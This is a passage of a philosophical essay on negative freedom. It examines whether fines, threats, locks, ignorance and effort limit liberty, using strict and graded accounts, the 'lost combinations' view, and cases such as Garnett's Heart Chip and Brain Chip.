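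Asking what a reasonable chooser would do gives a less exact answer. It is hard to believe that paying £61 to enter a spare room is reasonable but paying £62 is not. Schmidt doubts that there is any objective cut-off, and adds that any cut-off would shift with the person's other options. An option too bad to choose from a large and attractive set might be the best in a small and bad one. If the rest of the building were on fire and the spare room were the only safe place, it would be well worth paying £500 to enter.

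White's answer to the second point was to judge each action in isolation from the alternatives. Suppose someone threatens to torture and shoot a man unless he kills a stranger, and the law punishes killing with death even when the killer acted under threat. It seems wrong to say that he is free to take whichever option he prefers just because the other is worse. White would say that he is unfree to kill and also unfree not to kill.

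It follows that people sometimes do what they are unfree to do. Schmidt counts this against eligibility accounts, because on the strict test anyone who does something was free to do it. The objection is not very strong. We say that East Germans were not free to leave for the West, and we don't usually take this back for those who escaped. A strict theorist can explain why we talk this way, perhaps by saying that we have the law in mind, but it doesn't sound contradictory to say that someone who escaped was not free to leave.

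There are two replies to the worry about the cut-off itself. The first is that many useful words have vague boundaries. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. The second is that the strict test has a vague boundary too, since its defenders have to decide how likely someone must be to succeed at something before she counts as able to do it. Schmidt accepts this, but points out that an eligibility theorist has to draw the same boundary and another one for costs. He is right, although a second vague boundary may be worth having if it lets us say that the man facing the gunman is unfree.

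The better reply is to stop looking for the day on which Ruth became unfree. If any amount of difficulty counts, as it does on Berlin's list, each penny makes her slightly less free to enter, so there is no such day. We then can't answer yes or no to "Is Ruth free to enter?" and can say only how free she is. A court that has to decide for one side may still need a line, and it can draw one for its own purposes without claiming that freedom ends there. To combine these small losses with the rest of her freedom, we would need to weight them, which raises further problems.

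### Costlier than what?

A fine makes entering more expensive, and we can measure the increase against what entering cost before, what it normally costs, or what it ought to cost. These comparisons often give the same result. If there was no fine last week, few landlords charge one, and Ruth's lease entitles her to use the room, the fine adds £500 on all three. The results can differ when people change their prices or stop doing favours.

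White gave some weight to what people have good reason to expect. A father generally lends his son the car, but one evening he keeps the keys to stop him from going out. If the son can't go out without the car, his father has deprived him of the freedom to do so. White reasoned that other people's habits are part of our surroundings, so a change in them can obstruct us much as a change in the landscape can. White did not count bribes as obstructions, because someone who turns a bribe down is no worse off than before. But if the owner had paid Ruth every month to stay out of the room and she had good reason to rely on the money, losing it could count as a cost of going in.

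Miller describes a man who gives his neighbour home-grown tomatoes out of kindness. One week he is short of cash and asks for a reasonable price, twenty pence a pound. The tomatoes now cost more than they used to, and perhaps more than the neighbour had reason to expect. Miller thinks nobody would say this limits the neighbour's freedom. Schmidt replies that the neighbour has less freedom overall, though nobody has made him unfree to get tomatoes without paying. Even so, it would be strange to say the gardener had put an obstacle in his neighbour's way.

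Measuring an action's cost against the past can also leave out costs that should count. Robert Nozick, in his work on coercion, imagined a master who beats his slave every morning. One day the master says he will skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. If the slave refuses, he gets the beating he would have got anyway. Compared with the past, or with what is normal for him, refusing costs him nothing, so the beating would not limit his freedom to refuse.

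We could avoid both results by comparing the action with what people are owed. The gardener does not owe his neighbour tomatoes, whereas the master owes it to the slave not to beat him at all. But if only costs that wrong someone can limit freedom, a prisoner who deserves his sentence has lost no freedom. G. A. Cohen made this objection to Nozick's view of freedom, which depends on moral rights. Brookes agrees with Cohen that whether someone is unfree is a separate question from whether the interference is justified.

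Miller's account is a compromise. He asks whether anyone has to give a justification, and leaves open whether it is a good one. The judge has to justify the prison sentence, and the master the beating, but the gardener probably doesn't have to justify charging for his own tomatoes. Like the strict test, this lets people agree on who is unfree before they settle what is just. They may still disagree about who owes a justification, for example when someone stops doing a neighbour a favour, but this is a smaller disagreement than one about justice as a whole.

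Graded theorists can also say how difficult an action is now without using a baseline. Ruth will take seven hours on average to open the lock, whatever the door was like last year. She needs a baseline only to claim that the owner has made it harder for her to enter and so has limited her freedom.

### Whose costs count?

If Ruth walks in, the fine will take the £300 she has and leave her £200 in debt. A neighbour with £50,000 in the bank will hardly notice it. It would be strange to say that the owner has limited their freedom equally. White wrote that a fine of a few hundred dollars would not significantly deprive a wealthy man of freedom. To discourage all his tenants about equally, the owner would do better to fine each of them a month's income.

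White went further and measured costs by each person's own desires and values. A believer who wants to be a martyr may welcome a prison sentence for practising his religion. The sentence is then not a cost to him, and White accepted that such a penalty need not make him unfree. This raises the problem of the contented slave again. If a government persecuted a church for so long that all its members came to want martyrdom, White's test would imply that they had become free to worship, although the law and the prisons were the same as before.

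Berlin's list has some protection against this. It includes a possibility's importance in the person's own plan of life, which falls if he stops caring about it, but also the value his society puts on it. If the slave no longer wants to leave, the value others put on being able to leave still counts, but this helps only if his society values the right things.

A more direct reply uses Benn and Weinstein's reasonable chooser. We can ask how bad a penalty would be for a reasonable person in the agent's position. That position should include her money, health and skills, because these affect how great a burden the penalty is, but not any unusual liking for the penalty. The £500 fine is then a heavy burden for Ruth and a light one for her rich neighbour. Prison counts against the martyr's freedom to worship, and a whipping for going through the gate counts against the slave's freedom to leave,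 however contented he is. Freedom still depends on desires in this account, but on a reasonable person's desires rather than the agent's own.

(Kristjánsson's reasonable person can't do this job. His standard applies to the person who leaves an obstacle in place, so in Ruth's building it tells us what to expect of the owner and nothing about how much Ruth should mind the fine.)

Schmidt rightly objects that an objective standard requires assumptions about value that people may dispute, and some of the disputes are difficult. Suppose an employer tells his staff that they will lose a day's pay unless they work on Saturdays. Most of them mind a little, but one is a Jew who keeps the Sabbath. If we use a typical employee's desires, giving up Saturdays costs her no more than the others, which is surely wrong. If we give the reasonable chooser her religion, we get the right answer, but we then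 have to explain why the martyr's religion doesn't count in the same way when he says he would like to go to prison.

One solution is to let a person's convictions increase a cost but never reduce it. Working on Saturday would then be a greater cost for the observant employee than for her colleagues, and prison would count as the same cost for the martyr as for anyone else. No one could become freer by learning to like a penalty. Ruth could still become less free by developing a horror of fines, which is strange, but her landlord would have no reason to try to change her desires.

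## Penalties and threats as lost combinations of actions

A graded account depends on how much a person minds a penalty, or how much she ought to mind it. Several defenders of the strict test think they do not need to know this to explain why threats and fines make people less free. According to Garnett, J. P. Day, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer all accept that a threat leaves each single action possible, but say it makes some combinations of actions impossible.

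Impossibility remains the test. The only change is that it now applies to sets of actions as well as to single ones.

### Keeping the wallet

Suppose a mugger threatens to stab a man unless he hands over his wallet. The mugger means it, and after a stabbing he would run away without the wallet. The argument goes like this:

1. Before the mugger turned up, the man could keep his wallet and he could walk home. He could also do both.
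2. He can still keep his wallet, because nothing stops him from holding on to it.
3. He can still walk home, if he hands the wallet over.
4. If he keeps the wallet, the mugger will stab him, and with that wound he won't be able to walk home.
5. So he can no longer keep the wallet and then walk home.

He also can't keep the wallet and play football on Saturday. If the wound would kill him, he can't keep the wallet and do anything afterwards. Another person makes these combinations physically impossible, so they meet the strict test for unfreedom. None of the five steps mentions what the man wants.

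Counting combinations is less odd than it may seem, because most of what we call single actions are combinations too. To visit her mother, Ruth has to catch a bus, get off at the right stop and ring a doorbell. If someone arranged things so that she could do any one of these but never all three in order, she would be unfree to visit her mother.

*Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella 2021) recounts a memory of Carter's that fits the idea well. When he was ten, his father took him to the border between West and East Germany and pointed out a soldier in a tower beyond a stretch of grass. His father told him that if he started across the grass, the soldier would shout "Halt!", and if he carried on, the soldier would shoot. Carter could have stepped onto the grass, but he couldn't have ignored the shout, kept walking and gone home afterwards.

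The soldier's readiness to shoot rules out that combination, whether or not anyone has announced it. So Steiner was right that making a threat takes no freedom away. But he thought people lose freedom only when someone carries out the threat, whereas on this account they lose it as soon as someone is ready to carry it out.

This idea helps with the two countries that ban the same newspaper. If the police would catch every reader, nobody in either country can read the paper and then spend the next ten years at home. The terrified citizens, none of whom is in prison, have lost this combination just as the brave ones have. If the police would miss some readers, the combination is possible but unlikely to succeed, and we need to know how probability affects freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar use of the idea for people who must bow and scrape to a master to get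 what they want. They may be able to reach the same goals as anyone else, but they can't both reach them and refuse to bow.

An offer differs from a threat because it adds combinations of actions without removing any. When the owner of the building offers Ruth £500 to stay out of the spare room, she can still go in and do everything afterwards that she could have done before. She can now also stay out and spend an extra £500. This is true whether or not she finds the offer attractive.

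The account also doesn't need a baseline to say that someone is unfree. In Nozick's example, a master will give his slave the usual beating unless the slave does him a favour. The master thus makes the slave unable to refuse and then do the things that a beaten man can't do. This makes the slave unfree in this respect, regardless of how the master treated him before or what the master owes him.

### A fine of £40

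We can count the combinations of actions that a fine removes. Suppose Ruth has £100 to spend, and the owner fines her £40 for entering the spare room and always collects it straight away.

| What Ruth does | Without the fine | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out, then spends £100 | Possible | Possible |
| Goes in, then spends £60 | Possible | Possible |
| Goes in, then spends £61 | Possible | Impossible |
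| Goes in, then spends £100 | Possible | Impossible |

She is still free to go in, and still free to spend £100, but she can no longer go in and also spend more than £60. In whole pounds, she could spend any of 101 amounts, from £0 to £100, and combine each with going in or staying out. The fine removes 40 of these 202 combinations.

A £1 fine would remove one combination and a £100 fine would remove a hundred. The loss grows with the fine, so we don't have to find the point at which a fine becomes large enough to count as a limit. If the owner raises the fine by a penny a day, each penny removes one more amount that Ruth could have spent after going in. The tenant whose father left his letters in the room would gladly pay, but if she has the same £100 as Ruth, she loses the same combinations. The sign on the door removes no combinations, so a strict theorist can now distinguish it from the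 fine.

A neighbour with £50,000 also loses 40 combinations, out of about 100,000. Whether he has lost as much freedom as Ruth depends on how we count combinations across everything a person can do.

The order of events matters too. If Ruth spends £80 first and goes in afterwards, the owner can take only £20. She will then have both entered the room and spent more than £60. The owner could take the other £20 from her wages next month, and then she would lose something she could have bought with it. But if she has no wages coming and owns nothing he can seize, she is what lawyers call judgment-proof, and half of the fine takes away none of her freedom.

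The explanation so far also assumes that someone who can't pay for a thing is unfree to have it. The fine removes combinations of actions only if this is true, and many liberals have denied it. A stab wound stops a man from walking home because of what it does to his body, but losing £40 does nothing to Ruth's body. With £60 in her purse, she can still pick up £80 worth of shopping and walk towards the door. If anything stops her, it is the shopkeeper.

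### What a price takes away

In *Freedom and Money*, Cohen sets out the argument that poverty is not a lack of freedom. The first premise is that interference by other people takes freedom away, but a lack of means does not. The second is that someone without money lacks means, and nobody is interfering with her. Cohen finds this reasoning in Berlin and Rawls as well as on the political right, although Berlin and Rawls both wanted governments to relieve poverty. He disputes only the second premise, because he wants to show that the poor lack freedom in his opponents' own sense of the word.

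One of Cohen's examples is a woman who can't afford the train to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk along the platform and climb aboard, but if she does so without a ticket, the staff will keep her off the train or put her off it. Cohen assumes that the authorities fully enforce the law, so she can't slip past. In another example, an airline stops one person from boarding a plane because she has no ticket, and a state stops another because she has no passport. It would be odd to say that only the second was unfree to board, since the airline blocks the first in the same way.

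The jacket in the shop is a similar case. Cohen says of a sweater in a department store that "no one is free to take the sweater without paying money". If the jacket costs £80, no customer, rich or poor, can take it and keep the £80. A customer with £80 loses only that combination of actions, because they can still take the jacket by paying, whereas a customer with £10 loses the single action of taking the jacket.

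Cohen then imagines a society without money, in which the state gives people tickets that list what they may do. Each ticket offers a choice between sets of actions, such as A, B and C, or B, D and E, and armed force stops anyone who tries to do something that isn't on her tickets. Cohen thinks that a sum of money is in effect a very general ticket. Ruth's £100 might allow her to buy a coat and a meal, or a train fare and a pair of shoes, but not all four. When the owner takes £40 from her, he crosses some of the sets off her ticket, and so does a shop that raises its prices. The comparison isn't exact, because a shop can give a coat away or refuse to sell it, but Cohen replies that shops rarely do either.

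This fills the gap in the example of the fine. It also implies that every price, even a fair one, limits freedom. When the gardener who used to give away his tomatoes starts charging for them, his neighbour loses the combination of having a pound of tomatoes and keeping his twenty pence. This counts against the gardener only if taking away any freedom is wrong, which Cohen doesn't assume. He points out that every form of society grants people some freedoms and denies them others, so we can't condemn a society just because its prices stop people from doing things.

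### Brief pain and shame

The stabbing and the fine both take away something people need for later actions, such as a healthy body or money, but some penalties don't. Suppose the owner gives Ruth an electric shock when she enters the room. It is extremely painful, but it lasts one second and doesn't injure her. Afterwards she can do everything she could have done without it. Most people would rather pay £1 than have the shock, yet the £1 fine seems to take away more freedom.

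Ruth can't thread a needle or finish a sentence during the shock, so she can't both go in and use that second as she likes. A strict theorist could count this as her loss of freedom, but that greatly understates it. If the owner gently held her still for a second instead, she would lose at least as many combinations, yet hardly anyone would stay out to avoid that. Counted this way, ten minutes of torture that caused no lasting harm would reduce her freedom about as much as ten minutes in a stuck lift.

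We could also say that Ruth has lost the combination of going in and staying free of pain. Garnett first describes the mugger's victim similarly, as losing the freedom to keep his wallet and not get stabbed. He then gives a more precise version in terms of later actions, which is probably wise. If avoiding pain can be part of a combination, it is hard to see why avoiding anything else can't be. When the owner's camera photographs Ruth in the room, she loses the combination of going in and staying out of his photographs. We would then have to explain why pain takes away more freedom than a photograph does, and the strict test rules out the natural explanation, which is that people mind pain more.

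Shame is easier to deal with. Suppose the owner puts up a notice naming every tenant who has been in the room. If this makes Ruth's neighbours stop letting her into their flats, she can no longer go into the room and then have tea with them. If they treat her as before and she merely blushes when she passes the notice, she can still do both. Strict theorists would have to say that being shunned makes people less free and that embarrassment doesn't, which seems reasonable.

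A threat to hurt somebody else is harder to explain this way. If the mugger threatens to hurt the victim's brother, the victim may be unable to both keep his wallet and play football with his brother on Saturday. But if the mugger threatens a stranger in another country, whom the victim would never have met, keeping the wallet would close off hardly any of the victim's own later actions. A decent person would still hand it over to save the stranger.

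The most consistent answer to these cases is to accept them. A strict theorist can say that the shock is bad because it hurts, and the threat to the stranger is bad because it exploits the victim's decency, even if neither takes away much freedom. Most penalties are wrong in more than one way, and a theory of freedom doesn't have to explain them all. The drawback is that a government could then control people with brief, agonising shocks while reducing their freedom only slightly.

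### Heart Chip

Garnett accepts that the mugger takes away combinations of actions, but he argues that this can't be all that is wrong with coercion from the point of view of freedom. In his first case, Heart Chip, A implants a chip in B's heart and always carries a remote control that can kill B instantly. A uses this threat to make B serve his every whim. After five years the chip fails, but nobody knows, and A and B continue as before for another five years.

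For the first five years, B could not defy A and then do anything else, because she would have been dead. For the next five, she could have refused to shine his shoes and gone on with her life, and Garnett stipulates that she would have suffered no other harm. By the strict test, then, A took away a great deal of B's freedom until the chip failed and none afterwards. Garnett agrees that the failure gave B something valuable, since what people can do matters even if they don't know they can do it. But B still spends her days obeying A to avoid being killed, and Garnett finds it perverse to call her perfectly free.

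Kramer counts ignorance as a limit when it is hard to overcome, but B could overcome hers by disobeying once, so on this view it does not prevent her from defying A. Garnett compares B to Kathy, a character in Kramer's example who stays in an unlocked shed because she thinks her kidnapper has locked it. Kramer considers Kathy free to leave.

A strict theorist might say instead that coercion always involves prevention, so if A prevents nothing in the last five years, he isn't coercing B. Garnett thinks this only adjusts the meaning of "coercion" to suit the theory. B is as much subject to A's will in the sixth year as in the fifth, and if we don't call that coercion, we'll need another word for it.

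Similar things can happen without implants. A mugger with a toy gun, who would run away if his victim refused, doesn't take away any combination of actions by frightening the victim. The government that bans a newspaper might have no police to arrest the readers. If everyone believed the threat, nobody would read the paper, but they would all be free to read it and then carry on living at home. The account of threats as lost combinations explains how a ban that would be enforced can reduce freedom even if nobody breaks it, but it can't explain how a bluff could do so.

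### Brain Chip

Garnett's second case, Brain Chip, involves no threat. A secretly implants a chip in B's brain that lets him change what B wants. If B has to choose between x and y and prefers x, A can strengthen her desire for y until she chooses y. He routinely does this to make her comply with his wishes.

Most negative theorists, including Carter and Kramer, think that manipulation of this kind can reduce freedom. Kramer argues that when people decide in advance what someone will choose, they preclude her from choosing anything else. Garnett argues that a strict theorist isn't entitled to say this about Brain Chip. Someone's preference for apples over oranges doesn't prevent her from choosing an orange, even if the preference is very strong. Strict theorists also say that a supremely virtuous person is free to do something wicked, though she almost certainly won't. Suppose B was 99 per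 cent likely to choose x, and the chip makes her 99 per cent likely to choose y. If the virtuous person is free to do something wicked, B must still be free to choose x.

Garnett doesn't think that A's having caused B's new preference makes it an obstacle. A breeze too light to hold you back still won't hold you back if it comes from somebody's fan. People also often change each other's preferences by giving good reasons. If a preference became an obstacle whenever somebody else caused it, anyone who persuaded B that y was better would be preventing her from choosing x.

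A better reply is based on what A is ready to do rather than on what B now wants. Suppose A watches B constantly and will use the chip again whenever she leans towards x. B's position is then rather like Ruth's when the owner will post a guard as soon as she takes an interest in the room. Garnett himself accepts that a chip would prevent B from choosing x if it made that choice physically impossible. But this reply doesn't cover the case in which A uses the chip once and leaves B with an ordinary strong preference, because nothing would then stop her if she chose x after all. Even when A is watching, he never blocks B's way as the guard would block Ruth's. A patient friend might talk B out of x just as reliably, and we wouldn't say he was preventing her from doing it.

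A strict theorist could instead agree that B has lost something, but call it positive freedom. Garnett replies that we don't need a theory of B's true self, or of how a rational person would choose, to see what is wrong. A is interfering with her, and negative theorists have always cared about the absence of interference.

### Prevention and coercion

Garnett concludes that negative freedom includes two separate goods. One is being unprevented, which means that other people haven't closed off one's opportunities. The other is being uncoerced, which means not acting under somebody else's will. A mugging victim lacks both, but a person can lack either without the other. The builders who walled up Ruth's spare room by mistake prevented her from entering it but didn't make her do anything. In the last five years of Heart Chip, A makes B do a great deal without preventing B from doing anything.

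This differs from the republican view, on which a slave is unfree even if her master never interferes with her, because he could interfere. In both of Garnett's cases, A actually interferes. Garnett's point is closer to a passage he quotes from Hayek, who wrote that the number of courses of action open to a person is important, but that how far the person follows his own plans instead of serving other people's is a separate question.

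A strict theorist can agree that A wrongs B for all ten years and that it is good to be uncoerced. I think her best reply uses Garnett's own distinction between the freedom of an action and the freedom of a person. B obeys unfreely throughout, just as a mugger's victim hands over his wallet unfreely, but it doesn't follow that there is anything B is unfree to do. If a doctor examined B in the tenth year and found the broken chip, he could truthfully tell her, "You've been free to leave for five years," and this would be painful to hear because she could have left and didn't.

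Garnett would answer that the two kinds of freedom can't differ this much. As with his example of the enslaved person, he would expect a negative theory to count B as substantially unfree, but the strict test does so only while the chip works. The doctor could also say, "You're free now," and B would know what he meant, although she can't do anything she couldn't do the day before. Both remarks seem true, which is hard to explain if they are about the same kind of freedom.

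## Difficulty as a lower chance of success

A penalty follows the action, so strict theorists can explain it by what the person can no longer do afterwards. That explanation doesn't fit the combination lock on the spare room very well, because the lock hinders Ruth before she enters and removes none of her options once she is inside. The strict test alone doesn't fit the lock well either, since it implies that telling Ruth the combination wouldn't make her any freer to get in within a minute.

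Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer avoid this result by taking probability into account. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain the idea in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*. For each action, or set of actions, we should ask how likely it is that someone would prevent the agent from performing it if she tried. The more likely this is, the more the obstacle adds to her unfreedom. Prevention is still the only thing that takes freedom away. On this approach, a difficult action is one at which the agent would probably fail.

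### Success given an attempt

In its simplest form, the measure is:

freedom to do *x* by time *t* = P(the agent does *x* by *t* | the agent tries to do *x*)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the right-hand side is the agent's chance of success if she tries. This chance is 0 when Ruth faces the bricks and 1 when she faces the open door with the sign. For the lock, it depends on how long she has.

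The measure is Ruth's chance of success if she tries, so it doesn't depend on what she wants. Whether she will be in the room tonight depends both on how likely she is to try and on how likely she is to succeed if she does. Suppose the door is open, but the room interests her so little that she has only a one in a hundred chance of trying to enter. It would be absurd to call her 99 per cent unfree to enter. A £500 fine might cut the chance that she tries from one in two to one in fifty, but she would still get in whenever she tried. The measure therefore can't explain what is wrong with fines, and strict theorists have to appeal instead to the combinations of actions that a fine rules out. Similarly, a master who teaches his slave to be content makes her less likely to try the gate, but because the gate is locked, her chance of success if she tries is zero whatever she wants.

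The condition also helps with the case of the owner who posts a guard only when a tenant takes an interest in the room. Anyone who tried to enter would have taken an interest first, so the guard would be there. So Ruth's chance of success is low even when the doorway is empty and she is thinking about something else.

This measure of difficulty uses Ruth's own chance of success, given the strength, skill and equipment she has. Most people who try to swim the English Channel have trained for it, so their success rate is no guide to what would happen if she tried.

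Ruth might also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of running a mile in under three minutes, which he can't do although nobody is stopping him. We can measure how far the owner has limited Ruth's freedom by comparing her chance of success with and without his interference. Suppose she isn't very agile and climbs the garden wall in one attempt out of five. After the owner greases the top, she succeeds in one out of twenty. He is responsible for the drop from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, but she would have failed 80 per cent of the time without the grease.

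The measure also lets the account of threats as lost combinations cover cases where the police catch only some readers of the banned newspaper. Suppose a reader has a 1 per cent chance of being arrested each week, whatever happened in earlier weeks. Someone who reads a single issue has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding arrest, while someone who reads the paper every week for a year has about a 59 per cent chance. The law hardly affects the freedom to read one issue and stay out of prison, but it takes away a large part of the freedom to be a regular reader and stay out of prison.

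### How free is Ruth to open the lock?

Suppose the owner fits a stiffer lock, so that each combination takes ten seconds to try instead of five. Ruth can try all 10,000 combinations in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours. If she never tries the same one twice, her chance of being inside after *n* tries is *n* in 10,000. That is 3.6 per cent after an hour and 86.4 per cent after 24 hours. If she has a week, she can work at the lock for four hours a day and be certain to get in.

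Now suppose the lock jams for good after three wrong tries. Her chance of opening it is 3 in 10,000, whether she has a week or a year. If the lock instead allows three tries a day, she gets 21 tries in a week and would need just over nine years to try every combination.

Her chance also depends on what she knows. If she has heard that the owner uses somebody's birthday, given as a day and a month, only 366 combinations are left. Assuming that each is equally likely, her chances are:

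| The lock and what Ruth knows | Chance of entry in one hour | Chance of entry in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited tries, no clue | 3.6% | 100% |
| Unlimited tries, knows it is a birthday | 98% | 100% |
| Three tries a day, no clue | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Three tries in all, no clue | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three tries in all, knows it is a birthday | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Knows the combination | 100% | 100% |

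Her chance of success also depends on her method. If she guesses at random and keeps no record, she will repeat some guesses, and after 10,000 tries her chance is only about 63 per cent. So we can't work out how much freedom a lock takes away by examining only the lock.

It is less clear what kind of probability this is. Suppose the combination is 4729 and Ruth plans to start at 0000 and count upwards. She will open the door on her 4,730th try, after about thirteen hours. Someone who knew both facts would give her no chance of opening it in the first hour. We get the figure of 3.6 per cent by ignoring her plan and treating every order in which she might try the combinations as equally likely. That seems reasonable, since she has no reason to prefer one order to another, but it is a choice about what to hold fixed. Two people could agree on every fact about Ruth and the lock and still give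 different figures for her freedom. This is awkward for strict theorists, who want people to be able to agree on who is unfree, though the disagreement isn't about values.

A percentage also isn't a yes-or-no answer. Garnett's (2007) *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* uses a yes-or-no definition, on which someone is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Ruth would get in if she had a week, but with only an hour she probably wouldn't. The definition is close to how we normally talk, since we don't say that a novice can hit the bull's eye just because one dart in a hundred lands there. But under this definition, a 3.6 per cent chance counts the same as a 0.03 per cent chance. If the owner removed the limit of three tries, Ruth's chance of getting in within the hour would rise more than a hundredfold, and it seems wrong to say that this made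 no difference to her freedom. Garnett sets the timing of actions aside in a footnote, which is reasonable for his purposes, but whether Ruth would get in depends almost entirely on how long she has.

### Ignorance

Ruth could open the lock in ten seconds if she knew the combination, so her ignorance is part of what keeps her out. On Garnett's definition, ignorance can be an obstacle because someone who has no idea how to do something won't succeed by trying.

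But ignorance can also stop people from trying. Kathy stays in the unlocked shed because she thinks it is locked, though she would get out if she pushed the door. Her chance of success if she tries is 100 per cent, so by this measure she is free to leave, as Kramer also concludes. His conclusion fits his general account, on which being free to do something means having the opportunity to do it, whether or not one takes it.

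Kathy can be compared with a prisoner who doesn't know the code for the keypad by her cell door. The code is on a slip of paper somewhere in the cell. If the slip is in one of the 200 books on her shelf, and she needs a minute to leaf through each, she can find it within three hours and twenty minutes. If it is sealed inside the wall and she has no tools, she can't get at it, although it is only a few inches away. Kramer counts ignorance against freedom only when it is hard to overcome. He can therefore say that the prisoner is free to leave by this evening if the slip is in a book, but not if it is in the wall, unless the keypad gives her enough time and tries to guess the code.

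Ignorance is an obstacle if it would make an attempt fail. If it only makes someone think there is no point in trying, she still has the freedom but doesn't use it. The measure therefore can't rely on the agent's own estimate of her chances. Kathy would put hers at zero, so we would have to call her unfree if we used her estimate.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks. The prisoner with the books can be out by evening only if she thinks of searching them. If it never occurs to her that the code might be in the cell, she may try to leave only by kicking the door and shouting. We then have to decide whether an attempt includes only what she would think of doing or also what a more resourceful person would try. I would include only what she would think of, allowing for anything she would find out along the way. On this reading, Kathy is still free to leave, because she would learn the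 truth as soon as she pushed the door.

The prisoner's chance of success also depends on how her action is described. Suppose the code is 4729. She can physically press those four keys in that order, and she would certainly succeed if she tried. If she tried to open the door, she would probably fail, even though pressing those keys is opening the door. Garnett describes Steiner, Carter and Kramer as measuring freedom by the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents, and nothing prevents any movement of her fingers. To say that she isn't free to open the door this minute, they have to consider the action as she understands it. That brings her beliefs, though not her desires, into the account, and pure theories are supposed to leave beliefs out.

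Perhaps this doesn't matter much. People who adopt a strict view mainly want to avoid the conclusion that a contented slave can become free by wanting less, and taking beliefs into account doesn't bring that problem back. A slave who wrongly believes that the locked gate is open would still fail to get through it.

It may also matter who caused the ignorance. According to Garnett, most negative theorists now accept that ignorance can be an obstacle to freedom if other people are responsible for it in the right way, as when an owner keeps his combination secret. Garnett himself counts ignorance as an obstacle whoever caused it. Suppose the owner told Ruth the combination last year and she has forgotten it. Her chance of getting in is the same as if he had never told her. There is a good case for calling her unfree, and not merely unable, even though she is partly to blame. Kramer's definition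 of unfreedom depends on whether she would be able to enter if other people's actions weren't preventing her, and she would, because without the owner's lock she could just walk in.

### Sure to succeed, but exhausting

Suppose the owner replaces the lock with a steel shutter, which Ruth can raise by turning a heavy crank 10,000 times. Each turn takes ten seconds, so raising the shutter takes as long as trying every combination, but the time needed doesn't depend on luck. If she turns the crank for four hours a day, she is certain to be in the room by the end of the week. The probability measure therefore gives the same result for the crank as for an open door, at least for that deadline, although the crank is much harder to get past.

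Strict theorists can explain part of the difference by pointing to combinations of actions that Ruth can no longer perform. A week has 168 hours, so if she spends 28 of them at the crank, she has only 140 left for other things. If her arms are too sore for tennis on Sunday, she also can't both enter the room and play tennis. Moen (2024) takes this approach in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, holding that someone who makes an action more costly interferes with an agent only if she becomes unable to do something, which may be to perform that action together with others. Strict theorists have to treat the slow combination lock the same way. Over a week it doesn't stop Ruth from entering, but it may take up 28 hours that she could have spent elsewhere.

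Another part of the difference is a risk of failure after all. If Ruth can just manage to turn the crank on a good day, then on a bad day she can't, whereas a stronger neighbour would succeed every time. When people say something is hard, they often mean they are close to the limit of what they can do, where they do sometimes fail.

These two explanations account for more than one might expect, but not for how the effort feels. Suppose Ruth has to hold down a light lever for 28 hours in all, instead of turning a crank. She can sit in an armchair, but she can't do anything else while she holds it. She is certain to succeed with either device. If the crank doesn't tire her for long, both also take up the same time and rule out nearly the same combinations, yet hardly anyone would choose the crank.

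Graded theorists can count this difference directly. On Berlin's list, a difficulty counts even if it involves no lost time or risk of failure. Woodard (2025), reviewing George Rainbolt's book *Freedom as Non-Constraint*, says that Rainbolt also groups difficulty in doing something with inability to do it, as one kind of unfreedom.

We can measure how much force the crank requires, or what share of her strength Ruth has to use, without asking whether she minds. This is a reasonable reply to a strict theorist, who will object that how much people mind effort depends on their preferences, and that some tenants might enjoy the exercise. A fine is different, because it is hard to say how heavy a burden £500 is without saying something about what people want the money for.

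However, if the crank limits a keen rower as much as someone who hates exercise, its unpleasantness can't be what makes it a limit. Turning it takes strength and time that both of them could have used for something else, and strict theorists already count that as lost combinations. If the unpleasantness does matter, the rower is less limited than the person who hates exercise, and the account depends on preferences again. So a graded theorist who wants effort to be a separate limit probably has to consider preferences, perhaps by asking how much a reasonable person would mind the work.

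The strict theorist also has trouble saying when someone has stopped trying. Suppose Ruth gives up on Wednesday after ten hours at the crank. If she collapsed, she tried and failed. If she got bored, she stopped trying, and not getting in doesn't show that she was unfree to get in. But people who give up are often both tired and fed up, and may not know whether they could have gone on.

A government that wants to spend less on a benefit could make the application form sixty pages long and pay everyone who completes it. Suppose half of those who start the form never finish. If trying means working through to the last page, everyone who tries succeeds, and the form prevents nobody from getting the money. If trying means starting, half of them fail, but some fail only because they didn't want the money enough to continue, so the measure again depends on motivation. A strict theorist should choose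 the first definition and say that the form takes a few evenings from each applicant. That is consistent, but a few evenings are a very small part of what a person can do in a year, and the form has kept half of the applicants from money they were entitled to. I think a graded account describes this case better, even though it has to assume something about how much form-filling we can reasonably expect of people.

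### Must interference be impossible or only improbable?

A parallel dispute concerns how safe people have to be from interference to count as free. Republicans such as Philip Pettit think that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if he will almost certainly never stop her from doing anything. On the probability measure, she has a good deal of freedom, though usually less than someone with no master. Moen explains that Pettit objects because, if freedom could depend on other people's goodwill, a slave could become free by currying favour with her master, which seems as wrong as becoming free by wanting less. Carter and Shnayderman reply that a slave who has to flatter her master is less free on their view too, because she has lost some combinations of actions. They add that a master so unlikely to interfere would be very unusual, and that his slave would have no cause for the constant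 fear that worries republicans.

Pettit's critics also point out that interference is never impossible. Carter and Shnayderman say that anyone walking down the street could be stabbed in the back with a kitchen knife, so if the mere possibility took freedom away, nobody would be free to do anything. Republicans answer that what matters is whether others could interfere with impunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether prosecuting 70 per cent of stabbings would be enough, and whether a stabbing doesn't make its victim unfree even if the attacker always ends up in court. A more recent republican proposal is to ignore a possible interference if nobody would act differently on learning that it wasn't going to happen, but critics reply that this just means it is very unlikely. Moen adds that we can protect people from each other only by interfering with them, for example with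 guards and electric fences, and that no amount of protection would make them completely safe. The critics seem right about the street, where a tiny risk of being stabbed leaves Ruth almost as free to walk as she would be without it. The kind master is a harder case, because he could stop his slave from doing anything. Even so, it is easier to believe that nobody should have such power over her than that she is unfree to walk through a gate he is certain to leave open.

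## Measuring total freedom under each test

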